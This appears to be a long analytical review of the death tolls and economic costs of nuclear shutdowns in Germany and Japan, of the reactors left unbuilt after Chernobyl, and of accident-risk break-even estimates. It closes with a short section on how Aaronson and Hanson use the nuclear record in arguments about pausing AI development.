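He and Tanaka value these deaths by the years of life lost. People over 65 in Japan can expect to live about 14 more years, or 17 percent of a lifetime, so the paper values each death at 17 percent of an $8 million value of a statistical life (VSL). The annual loss comes to $10.3 billion. Using the full VSL for every death, as Jarvis and colleagues did for Germany, would raise it to about $62 billion. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the people who died were probably frailer than average for their age.

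### The earthquake and an ageing population

The earthquake makes it harder to attribute the deaths to the shutdown, because it also wrecked fossil-fuel power stations. Eastern Japan would have had some of its 2011 electricity shortage even if every undamaged reactor had kept running. The region had rolling blackouts immediately after the earthquake, and factories and other large users had to cut their peak use by 15 percent that summer, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*.

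This problem is smaller from 2012 onward, when almost every region had a saving target, including regions far from the earthquake such as Kansai, where idle reactors caused the power shortage. As a check, He and Tanaka replaced the saving targets with the share of each prefecture's electricity that had come from reactors since shut down. Hot days were again deadlier where that share was larger, which ties the deaths more directly to the loss of nuclear power.

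Japan's ageing population is a weaker objection. The number of very old people grew every year, which would have raised total deaths anyway, but both studies adjust for yearly changes in each place and measure whether extreme temperatures became more deadly. Ageing would bias their results only if it made people more vulnerable to heat or cold faster in the regions that had relied on nuclear power. He and Tanaka found no link between saving targets and the share of people over 65. They did not separate people in their late sixties from those over 85, so they cannot rule out a small bias from ageing.

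### The halt or the way Japan managed it?

A government can close reactors without telling elderly people to turn off their air conditioning. It could ask offices and factories to save more electricity, exempt the elderly from the energy-saving campaign, or help poor households pay their winter bills. He and Tanaka found that saving electricity did more harm in poorer and hotter prefectures, which suggests that such protection would have mattered most there. Deaths that a better campaign would have prevented are partly due to how the government managed the shutdown.

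But the shutdown created the electricity shortage, and every way of dealing with it had drawbacks. If nobody had saved electricity, Japan might have had blackouts, which would have cut off air conditioning altogether. Raising prices enough to balance supply and demand would probably have moved some of the harm from summer to winter. He and Tanaka could not put a value on the blackouts that saving electricity prevented, so their estimate shows the harm from the campaigns but not whether Japan would have been better off without them.

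Restarting the reactors or running the campaigns differently might have prevented many of the same deaths, so it makes little sense to give each decision a fixed share of the blame. The campaigns should be compared with other ways of getting through a summer without reactors, and the shutdown with running the undamaged reactors. The deaths attributed to the shutdown should include those from a realistic response to the shortage, which in 2011 meant a response designed within weeks.

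Much of the harm came from how quickly Japan shut down its reactors. The government made no requests to save electricity in 2016 or 2017, although only five reactors were running in February 2018. By then the country could manage without most of its reactors and without asking people to turn off their air conditioning. Household electricity prices stayed high for longer, remaining at least 10 percent above their pre-2011 level in every year from 2015 to 2019, according to Neidell and colleagues.

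## What did the reactors never built cost?

Researchers could use past output to estimate the electricity lost when Germany and Japan shut down reactors that had been running for years. This method doesn't work for reactors that were never built, but they may matter more, because the world's nuclear fleet almost stopped growing after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that this slowdown has led to the loss of 318 million life-years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

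That is more than 8 million life-years a year. By comparison, if each person lost 14 years, the 1,142 extra deaths a year that Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the German closures come to about 16,000 life-years.

The July 2024 draft is marked preliminary, and Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* lists a major revision as still to come. A January 2025 conference abstract by Wang, Makarin and Qian adds evidence from the Soviet Union and China but gives no new estimate of life-years. The Economic Report of the President, an annual White House publication, has nevertheless cited the paper, and the magazine Reason reported the results in *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*.

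### A trend carried forward for 38 years

Makarin and colleagues counted the operating reactors in each of the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They compared the average yearly growth before and after Chernobyl, and found that the typical country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. They then multiplied:

0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 missing reactors

389 reactors × 816,058 life-years each ≈ 318 million life-years

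Extending each country's earlier trend gives 173 missing reactors for the United States and 40 for Britain. The counterfactual world has about 830 reactors instead of the 441 now in operation.

The count of missing reactors depends heavily on the statistical model. When Makarin and colleagues adjust for national income, the yearly drop grows to 0.683 reactors per country, which would mean about 880 missing reactors. Allowing each country its own long-run trend gives about 790. The 0.301 estimate also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 70 missing reactors to 710.

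### From satellite images to life-years

The estimate of 816,058 life-years comes from satellite images from 2001 to 2020 that measure haze, or how much particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight. Makarin and colleagues followed the city nearest to each nuclear plant and found that haze fell by about a fifth after the plant's first reactor started. They left China out of this estimate because nuclear power played little part there until after 2014. With China included, haze fell by 28 percent, perhaps because China closed fossil-fuel plants more forcefully when its reactors opened.

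They converted haze into PM2.5 with a NASA formula, and PM2.5 into life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index. Multiplying by the local population gave the life-years saved per plant. They assumed the unbuilt plants would have been in areas at least as populated as those around existing plants.

This calculation has several problems. One is that the pollution effect is per plant, while 389 is the number of missing reactors, and many plants have more than one. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. If the missing reactors had been grouped in the same way, there would be about 225 missing plants and 184 million life-years lost.

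The calculation also counts the full 816,058 life-years for every missing reactor, whether it would have opened in 1987 or 2023. The index estimates the gain from breathing cleaner air over a long period, which a reactor that opened last year would not have provided yet.

The American figure, 141 million life-years, has the weakest basis. The estimated effect of a plant opening on air pollution comes only from plants that opened between 2001 and 2020, and the United States opened almost none in those years. The figure therefore depends on plants in other countries, many of them in Asia, where the power stations they replaced may have been much dirtier than American ones.

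A fall of a fifth is also surprisingly large for a single power plant, since traffic, factories, farms and desert dust all add to haze. Makarin and colleagues found no decline in haze before the plants opened, so governments probably did not just build them where the air was already improving. But a local clean-up that began when a plant opened would produce the same pattern.

The last conversion may be too high as well. The index draws on studies of very polluted air, such as *New Evidence on the Impact of Sustained Exposure to Air Pollution*, which covers areas around China's Huai River. *Beyond Mean Exposure* (Ghaddar, Babiarz and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relationship between pollution and deaths has a different shape at low and high concentrations, so a single conversion rate may not suit both Ohio and northern China.

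Makarin and colleagues use their estimates to illustrate that the air would probably have been much cleaner if reactor building had continued, but they warn that the estimates "should not be interpreted literally". Klement ignores this warning in *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, where he divides the 318 million life-years by a lifespan of 80 years to get the death toll in his title. But people who die from air pollution usually lose only part of a lifetime. If each lost 14 years, the same total would mean about 23 million deaths.

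### Comparing the estimates per unit of electricity

Two other studies provide a check on that number. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated how many deaths the world's existing reactors prevented. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* (Lang, 2017) estimated how many more deaths the world could have avoided if it had kept building reactors.

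| Estimate | Nuclear electricity (TWh) | Deaths prevented or preventable | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen: reactors that ran, 1971–2009 | about 67,000 | 1.84 million | 27 |
| Lang: steady building, 1985–2015 | 69,000 | 4.2 million | about 60 |
| Lang: accelerating building, 1980–2015 | 186,000 | 9.5 million | 51 |
| Makarin and colleagues: 389 missing reactors, 1986–2024 | about 52,000 | about 23 million | about 440 |

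The last row assumes that the missing reactors would have opened at an even pace, that each would have had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and run at 80 percent of it, and that each death meant 14 lost years of life. In the figures Kharecha and Hansen use, coal power causes about 29 deaths per TWh in Europe, with a range of 7 to 114, and about 77 in China. A rate of 440 deaths per TWh is not plausible even if coal had replaced every missing reactor.

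If the rate is instead 29 to 60 deaths per TWh, the 389 reactors would have prevented 1.5 to 3.1 million deaths, saving 21 to 43 million life-years, less than a seventh of the published total. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thinks the air-quality index is on the high side but accepts the conclusion that Chernobyl killed far more people by slowing construction than through radiation. The lower figures still support that conclusion, provided the accident caused a substantial part of the slowdown.

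Kharecha and Hansen have the firmest starting point, because the reactors existed and their output is on record. They had to assume what would have run instead, and chose coal for every reactor that ran above 65 percent of capacity and gas for the others, which made coal about 95 percent of the replacement. The rule is crude, but the result is reasonable for the period, because most reactors date from before 1990 and gas plants efficient enough to run around the clock became available only after that. In Germany after 2011, coal's share was about 65 percent.

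The death rate is a larger source of uncertainty. It could be about four times higher or lower, so the 1.84 million could be fewer than 500,000 or more than 7 million. A group led by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool criticised the study. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied having assumed that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

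Lang's steady case adds 30 gigawatts of reactors a year from 1985, the actual pace in the mid-1980s. The accelerating case fits a curve to construction starts from 1960 to 1976 and extends it to 2015, by which time nuclear power would have replaced all of the world's coal power and 76 percent of its gas power. Lang concedes that this is unlikely because cheaper electricity would probably have raised demand instead.

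Lang also projected the early fall in building costs forward. Until 1967, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new US reactor by 23 percent. If that had continued, a US reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015, far less than any competing power plant. The actual cost was several thousand dollars per kilowatt.

### Did Chernobyl stop the building?

A reactor takes about seven years to build, so the number that open in a given year reflects decisions made long before. This is the main weakness in the 389 figure. Makarin and colleagues looked for a break in the number of operating reactors, but orders had stopped growing much earlier.

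*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that US regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974, the highest number ever, and none between 1979 and 2012. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, 94 US reactors were at some stage of construction. Companies finished 52 and cancelled 42. The finished reactors kept the fleet growing through the 1980s, which is why Tabarrok found it surprising that Three Mile Island had so little effect. Once they were done, the fleet would have stopped growing even without Chernobyl.

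Poberejsky and Gex attribute about 200 unbuilt US reactors to Three Mile Island, more than the 173 that Makarin and colleagues attribute to Chernobyl. The two counts largely cover the same reactors. Poberejsky and Gex got their figure by comparing the real United States with a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of other countries whose fleets had grown in a similar way before 1979. But American orders had already been falling for five years before the accident, and about 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations came before it.

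Worldwide, construction starts peaked in 1976, by Lang's count. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 reactors opened each year in the fifteen years before Chernobyl, and that the rate had fallen to four a year five years after it. Most reactors due to open in 1991 would have started construction before the accident, so much of that drop would have happened anyway. In Italy, too, local opposition meant that by the early 1980s only one of the four nuclear stations on order had a realistic chance of completion, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017).

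Several other things were happening at the same time.

Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have covered average consumption in 2016. Power companies that had ordered plants to meet the forecast demand had good reason to cancel them.

Between 1968 and 1978, the real cost of building a US reactor rose about sevenfold, while the cost of coal plants less than doubled over a longer period. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) attributes part of the increase to long licensing procedures and adds that a glut of cheap oil and gas made nuclear power less attractive.

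High interest rates made this worse, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion a year for seven years to build a reactor and repays the debt over the next 40. It would pay about $400 million a year at 4 percent interest and about $1.2 billion a year at 12 percent. Yields on ten-year US government bonds averaged more than 10 percent in every year from 1980 to 1985, and power companies had to pay higher rates than the government.

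These causes are partly tied to the fear of accidents. Regulators changed safety rules while plants were under construction, which caused delays and expensive rebuilding. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that US states with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Lang suspects the protest movement of the mid-1960s was the root cause. South Korea is good evidence that high costs were not inevitable. After 1972, the cost of building a reactor there fell by about a third with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity.

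Chernobyl also contributed to some of the slowdown in reactor building. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. An accident can delay reactors already under construction. But if slower growth in demand would have ended most orders anyway, the deaths those reactors would have prevented are not a cost of the reaction to Chernobyl. The accident's share of these deaths could be large in countries that were still ordering reactors in 1986, and is probably small in the United States.

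### How fossil-fuel interests used the accident

Makarin and colleagues argue that companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels helped turn public fear into policy. Donations to US congressional candidates from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle, relative to donations from other companies. The increase came from more companies giving, with no clear rise in how much each one gave.

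Members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often after Chernobyl, especially on close votes. Before the accident, members who received more voted against it less often. Comparing each member with his or her own earlier record rules out the explanation that some members were always hostile to nuclear power, but not the possibility that companies gave more to members who were already changing their minds.

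Similarly, newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before April 1986 published more anti-nuclear articles afterwards, although fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising.

The British evidence is clearer because mining unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament. The miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by mining unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches than other MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions did not, and the mining-sponsored MPs did not talk more about health or clean air, so general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

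Ordinary fear mattered too. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that people in Swedish towns with more radioactive fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, even after adjusting for the towns' earlier views on nuclear power.

None of this is enough to estimate a number of reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, and the US votes came after permits had dried up. Lobbying may have prevented a revival of nuclear construction in the United States, but it can't have caused the collapse in the 1970s.

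### Older reactors stayed in service

A halt to new construction can also make the existing technology less safe. Democracies needed the electricity, so they kept old reactors running past their planned retirement instead of replacing them with safer designs. After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies were on average 3.75 years older, relative to those in other countries, than the earlier pattern would predict.

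To estimate the effect on safety, Makarin and colleagues used a database of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014, most of them much smaller than a meltdown. Incidents became more frequent as reactors aged, and older designs had more of them at any given age. They used these patterns to predict each reactor's risk, and found that the slowdown raised the average predicted risk in democracies by 0.053, compared with a mean of 0.196 across all countries.

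This is a predicted increase of about a quarter, and the actual one could be smaller. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compiled the database. Their results in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) describe a fleet made up largely of second-generation reactors, and they leave the risk of each design to future research. There are few years of experience with newer designs to compare. Operators also got better at running old plants. US reactors produced only about 60 percent of their maximum output until 1985 but 90 percent by 2000. The 40-year limit on US operating licences came from economic and antitrust concerns, so a reactor that runs for longer is not necessarily past its safe life.

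Even so, the direction of the effect is plausible. A ban on new plants that leaves old ones running keeps new reactors from replacing the riskiest old ones, and supporters of a halt rarely account for this.

### Why longer counterfactuals are less certain

An error in the estimated building trend accumulates. If the estimate is one reactor a year too high, the calculation includes 50 reactor-years of imaginary output after ten years and about 720 after 38. The error in estimated deaths grows the same way, because each imaginary reactor is assumed to replace coal until the end of the period.

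The harm a reactor would have prevented also changed over time, as coal plants in rich countries installed scrubbers, gas became cheap, and wind and solar power arrived. A reactor that would have replaced a dirty coal plant in 1990 might have replaced a gas plant in 2015. Lang uses one death rate for coal throughout. Makarin and colleagues apply an effect measured after 2000 to reactors that would have opened in the 1980s, and they acknowledge that this could bias their estimate in either direction.

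The trend might have ended for some other reason, such as a recession, a fall in gas prices or another accident. If there was a 5 percent chance each year that something would stop construction for good, the expected number of missing reactors would fall from 389 to about 170.

Such assumptions add up quickly in Poberejsky and Gex's estimate. Their synthetic US fleet has 85 more reactors than the real one in 1990 and 190 more in 2010. They also assume that reactors would have become about three times as powerful if research had continued, which nobody has come close to achieving. Under these assumptions, nuclear power would have supplied 94 percent of US electricity and prevented 2.3 million deaths.

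Expert forecasts from the 1970s are weak support for Lang's accelerating case. Lang points out that the case gives 1,152 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, within the forecast range of 913 to 1,722, but the world had only 383 gigawatts in 2015. Although the forecasters could not have foreseen Chernobyl, they also greatly overestimated demand for electricity, and extending a trend from 1976 repeats their mistake.

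## How much accident risk did closing reactors remove?

Jarvis and colleagues estimated that lower accident risk and less waste from the German phase-out were worth only $0.2 billion a year. They relied on a 2013 review for the European Commission by the energy researcher William D'haeseleer, who estimated the external cost of nuclear accidents and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour.

For accidents, such figures come from multiplying the chance of an accident by the damage it would do, then dividing by the electricity produced. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage and happens once in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), each reactor has an expected accident cost of $5 million a year. For a reactor that generates 7 million megawatt-hours a year, that is about $0.70 per megawatt-hour. If accidents were ten times as frequent, it would be about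 $7.

D'haeseleer (2014), in *Synthesis on the Economics of Nuclear Energy*, warns that published cost figures range from advocates' rosy estimates to critics' exaggerated ones, so only order-of-magnitude estimates are meaningful. ExternE, a European Commission research network, estimated external costs of €2 to €7 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power and €20 to €150 for fossil fuels, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

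The published cost of the German closures, €3 to €8 billion a year, is roughly €55 to €150 for each megawatt-hour of lost nuclear output. The closures were worthwhile only if running the reactors would have caused at least that much harm per megawatt-hour. Even when Jarvis and colleagues assumed harm of $30 per megawatt-hour, about ten times the usual estimate, the benefit of closing the reactors was no more than $2 billion a year.

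### What Fukushima and Chernobyl cost

Estimates of Fukushima's cost have risen steeply. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists more than 5 trillion yen for compensation, 2.5 to 5.1 trillion for decontamination and 2 trillion for cleaning up the site. In December 2016 the Japanese government doubled its estimate from 11 to 22 trillion yen ($188 billion), according to Suzuki (2019). Jarvis and colleagues use an estimate of 35 to 80 trillion yen ($330 to $750 billion) from *Accident Cleanup Costs Rising to 35-80 Trillion Yen in 40 Years*, by the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank.

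Half of the top figure is the cost of treating contaminated water. Komori reports in *Think tank puts cost to address nuke disaster up to 81 trillion* that the total falls to 41 trillion yen, or about $370 billion, if the operator dilutes the water and releases it into the sea. Japan began doing this in August 2023, so $370 billion is now a better upper estimate than $750 billion.

The National Academies also list 7.3 trillion yen that power companies spent on fuel while Japan's other reactors stood idle. This is a cost of the shutdown, so adding it to the cost of the accident would count harm from the shutdown as a reason for shutting reactors down.

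The evacuation killed more people than radiation is likely to. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and cite a projection of 130 from radiation. At the time, they knew of no death directly attributable to radiation. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, use a lower count of at least 573 evacuation deaths but expect hundreds of later cancer deaths. At the $7.9 million per death that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, the brief's combined 1,362 deaths would cost about $11 billion, or 3 percent of $370 billion, so Fukushima, unlike the German closures, did mostly economic harm.

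Estimates for Chernobyl vary much more, because they depend on how many people the researcher includes. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 5,000 deaths. The low figure counts two workers killed in the explosion, 28 emergency workers who died of radiation sickness within weeks, and 19 survivors of radiation sickness who had died by 2006, mostly of causes not clearly linked to it. The high figure adds nine children who died of thyroid cancer and about 3,940 cancer deaths that United Nations scientists projected over 95 years among some 586,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas.

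Extending the same reasoning to everyone in Europe who received a small dose gives projections of tens of thousands of deaths. These projections assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The UN committee on radiation considers them extremely uncertain below about 0.1 sievert, where the evidence of harm is ambiguous. Pineda and colleagues, who work for a group that campaigns for nuclear power, exclude these higher projections from their range.

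Estimates of deaths from coal smoke also assume that risk rises in a straight line with exposure, so it would be inconsistent to accept the assumption for smoke and dismiss it for radiation without giving a reason. A fairly good reason is that researchers have observed higher death rates at the PM2.5 levels people ordinarily breathe, while any effect of very small radiation doses is too weak to detect.

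Pineda and colleagues estimate that a coal plant producing Chernobyl's planned output until 2023 would have killed between 34,000 and 106,000 people. More than a quarter of that output would have come from two reactors that never opened. Leaving them out lowers the minimum to about 24,000 deaths, which is well above the official estimates of the accident's death toll but within the range of the higher projections.

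### The break-even probability

Dividing the cost of a halt by the cost of the disaster it might prevent gives the break-even probability, the chance of disaster at which the expected benefit of the halt equals its cost. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that without the phase-out the last reactors would have closed in 2032 instead of 2022, so the policy reduced nuclear output for 21 years from 2011. At $12 billion a year, that costs about $250 billion. They set this against one accident at the top of the Japanese range:

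$250 billion ÷ $750 billion = 0.33

The phase-out would break even only if Germany otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident. At the published article's range of roughly $3.4 to $9 billion a year, the total cost is $71 to $189 billion and the break-even probability is much lower.

| Cost of the accident | Phase-out costs $12 billion a year | $9 billion a year | $3.4 billion a year |
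|---|---|---|---|
| $750 billion | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| $370 billion (water released into the sea) | 68% | 51% | 19% |
| $188 billion (Japanese government, 2016) | over 100% | about 100% | 38% |

A figure above 100 percent means that the phase-out would cost more than an accident that was sure to happen. The same is true of deaths alone, for almost any estimate of an accident's death toll. At 1,142 extra deaths a year, the closures would kill about 24,000 people over 21 years, as many as 18 accidents like Fukushima would. Only the highest projections of deaths from Chernobyl reach 24,000.

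### How likely was an accident in Germany?

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimate in the 2017 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Their 2015 preprint put the period at 50 years. The 60-year figure rests on moderately conservative assumptions and the 150-year figure on optimistic ones, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*.

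A 50 percent chance of an accident worldwide in 60 years corresponds to about 0.012 accidents a year, or 0.24 over 21 years. Germany had just under 4 percent of the world's reactors in 2011, so its share is a little under 0.01 accidents, or about a 1 percent chance of one over the 21 years. If the 50 percent chance is spread over 150 years instead, Germany's chance falls to 0.4 percent. The lowest break-even probability in the table is ten times the 1 percent estimate, and the original break-even probability is 33 times that estimate.

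The 1 percent figure probably overstates the risk the phase-out removed. It includes all 17 reactors for the whole 21 years, although nine kept running after 2011. It also leaves out any safety improvements since Fukushima.

It is harder to judge whether German reactors were safer than average. According to the 2015 preprint of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Western Europe had 12 accidents costing more than $20 million in 4,813 reactor-years between 1980 and 2014, about half the worldwide rate. But the researchers searched sources in English, so they may have missed more accidents in Germany than in the United States. An accident in densely populated Germany could also do more damage than one on the Fukushima coast.

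### What could justify the phase-out

Supporters of the phase-out can challenge most of the assumptions above. The table shows how much the expected savings change under different assumptions. Over the same 21 years, the closures cost $71 to $250 billion.

| Assumption | Expected savings over 21 years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Usual range for accidents and waste, €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour | 1 to 5 |
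| 1 percent chance of a $750 billion accident | 7 |
| Accidents as frequent as in the past (3.4 percent chance) | 25 |
| Highest frequency consistent with two past accidents (12 percent chance) | 91 |
| Heavy-tailed losses, up to 100 times Fukushima's | 17 |
| 1 percent chance, with the loss weighted 30 times for risk aversion | 220 |
| Waste disposal at ten times the US fee | 11 |

Only Chernobyl and Fukushima are large enough to count, so the historical accident rate is very uncertain. Rabl and Rabl (2013), in *External costs of nuclear*, assume one catastrophic accident worldwide about every 25 years, which gives Germany a 3.4 percent chance of one over 21 years. With only two accidents, the usual 95 percent range for the true rate runs from one-eighth of that estimate to 3.6 times it. At the top of that range, the phase-out would break even if its cost were near the bottom of the published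 estimates and an accident cost $750 billion.

That rate probably doesn't apply to Germany, though. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that Germany never used, and a 13-metre tsunami struck Fukushima. A German accident would need some other cause, as Three Mile Island had.

**Heavy-tailed losses.** A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Among nuclear accidents, very large losses are unusually common compared with moderate ones. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, lists the researchers' figures as $259 billion for Chernobyl, $166 billion for Fukushima and $15.5 billion for the next most costly event. The researchers' preprint had put Chernobyl's cost at $32 billion, which shows how uncertain even the cost of a past accident is.

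The 2015 preprint fits the losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^−0.55. Raising x tenfold divides that chance by only about 3.5. Each tenfold range of loss sizes therefore adds more to the expected loss than the range below it, and the expected loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit.

In the higher of the researchers' two sets of estimates, the world's expected loss is $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times Fukushima's cost, and $20.5 billion if it is 100 times. Germany's share of the $20.5 billion a year comes to $17 billion over 21 years. The highest limit is about $17 trillion, several times Germany's annual output.

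Some evidence suggests that the worst accidents are more frequent than even a Pareto distribution predicts. Of the 15 largest radiation releases in the preprint, four were far bigger than the rest and similar in size to each other, as if accidents run out of control past a certain point. Such outliers are called "dragon-kings". *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds the same pattern in costs, though the test is weak with so few accidents. The $20.5 billion estimate already allows for a heavier tail among the largest losses.

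People are often risk-averse, accepting a certain loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one even when the certain loss is bigger than the expected loss. CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, estimates that uninsured accident risk costs a few million euros per plant each year without risk aversion and dozens of times more with it, but says very little is known about how risk-averse people are. Multiplying the accident cost by 30 would nearly close the gap, even at the highest estimate of the closures' cost.

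Standard economic theory does not support such a large multiplier for a whole country. A $750 billion accident would cost about a fifth of Germany's annual output. A common formula assumes that an extra euro is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved. Under that formula, losing a fifth of income in one year counts as 1.25 times its money value. With much stronger risk aversion, where the extra euro is worth 16 times as much, the loss counts as 1.6 times its money value. Spreading the cost over 40 years brings the multiplier close to one.

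A larger multiplier would have to come from a particular dread of disasters. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) observes that plane and train crashes cause more emotion than road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France. Whether policy should follow that dread depends partly on how well people understand the risks. If Germans knew the odds and still preferred scattered deaths from smoke to a small chance of evacuating a region, there would be a democratic case for closing the reactors. But studies that Jarvis and colleagues cite suggest that the average person greatly overestimates how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill. RenewEconomy's *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* points out that the German anti-nuclear movement dates back to the 1970s. Its opposition was therefore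 not a panic over Fukushima, though a long-held view can still rest on a mistaken estimate of the risk.

**Distrust of official figures.** Engineers usually estimate accident risk by listing the ways a plant can fail and assigning a probability and a cost to each, which misses any failure that nobody thought of. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, includes a calculation that reactor cores have melted 32 times as often as theory predicts, or eight times as often if accidents caused by human error are excluded. Fukushima's owner considered building a 15-metre sea wall after an internal study in 2008 warned of a giant tsunami, but decided that the $1 billion cost was too high.

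The distrust is justified, but it barely changes the comparison, because the 1 percent estimate comes from a database of past accidents compiled by critics of the industry's calculations, and the $750 billion is about four times the Japanese government's estimate. Wheatley and colleagues complain that operators leave thousands of small events out of public databases. Adding them would hardly change the total cost, since the ten most expensive events make up about 94 percent of it, but it might show how often plants come close to disaster.

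**Waste.** The United States charged nuclear plants $1 per megawatt-hour to dispose of spent fuel. Ten times that amount would add only $11 billion to the expected savings, and nuclear operators often pay for disposal already. Germany has to build a permanent store for its existing waste whether or not it makes more. A dollar figure does not fully capture the objection to leaving dangerous material to people thousands of years from now, but the phase-out reduced that problem without removing it.

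Wallner and Mraz (2013), in a study for Vienna's environmental ombudsman, count the spread of nuclear weapons among the dangers of nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues leave weapons out of their estimates. If a nuclear war cost $10 trillion, the German closures would have to cut its probability by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points to pay for themselves. A reduction that large is hard to believe, because Germany had no weapons programme and its reactors were under international inspection. Germany also kept its uranium enrichment plant, which is a more direct route to a weapon than a power reactor.

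No single change makes a convincing case for the phase-out, but moderate versions of two of them can. If accidents are as frequent as in the past and people weigh a $750 billion loss at three times its monetary value, the expected savings rise to about $75 billion, slightly more than the lowest estimate of the closures' cost. The phase-out is therefore defensible if its cost was near the bottom of the published range, but justifying a cost in the middle or at the top takes several pessimistic assumptions at once.

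### Experience and a limit on losses

This kind of calculation is possible for nuclear power because reactors have a long record. The preprint covers about 13,900 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014, with 61 accidents costing more than $20 million. The smaller accidents help researchers estimate how often much larger ones should happen. They could not do this for a technology that has never had an accident.

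The calculation also needs a limit on the worst possible loss. Without one, the expected loss under the Pareto distribution would be infinite, and even a tiny chance of an accident would justify closing every reactor. Researchers don't know exactly what the limit is. The preprint suggests that an accident near New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions of dollars. But under an extension of its heavier-tailed estimates, Germany's expected losses would match even the lowest estimate of what the closures cost only if the limit were about 1,000 times the cost of Fukushima. That is $166 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

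## Does the nuclear evidence carry over to a pause on advanced AI?

Writers on both sides of the AI debate use nuclear power as evidence. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, responded to people who wanted to stop the development of language models or withdraw them from public use. He argued that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 80s, who felt certain they were saving the world, drove up the cost of reactors, which made the world rely more on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change.

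Aaronson was mainly warning against certainty. He added that the activists might yet prove to have saved civilisation, if warming from fossil fuels were all that prevented another ice age, and he distrusts detailed forecasts about AI, hopeful or grim. His essay of the following month, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, does not repeat the comparison and mentions nuclear safety only as a field that AI safety might come to resemble. He gives the race to build generative AI about a 2 percent chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance of playing a central part in saving humanity.

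His history is only partly right. US reactor orders were already falling in the mid-1970s, partly for economic reasons, so activism can't be the cause of all the fossil fuel burned since. Germany's closures support his argument better, because there a political decision led much more directly to extra coal burning.

### Other uses of the nuclear record

The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that opponents have often blocked big changes in some region for a time, that those regions did badly on average, and that anyone who wants to block AI therefore needs concrete reasons to think it unusually dangerous. He gives no figures. When a reader asked which changes had stayed blocked indefinitely, a reply that appears to be Hanson's named nuclear energy as the classic example. The reader objected that 94 reactors were operating in the United States and 63 in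 China, and the reply was that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger. Another reader argued that the record is biased, because when opponents of a harmful technology win, the harm never happens and nobody counts the block as a success.

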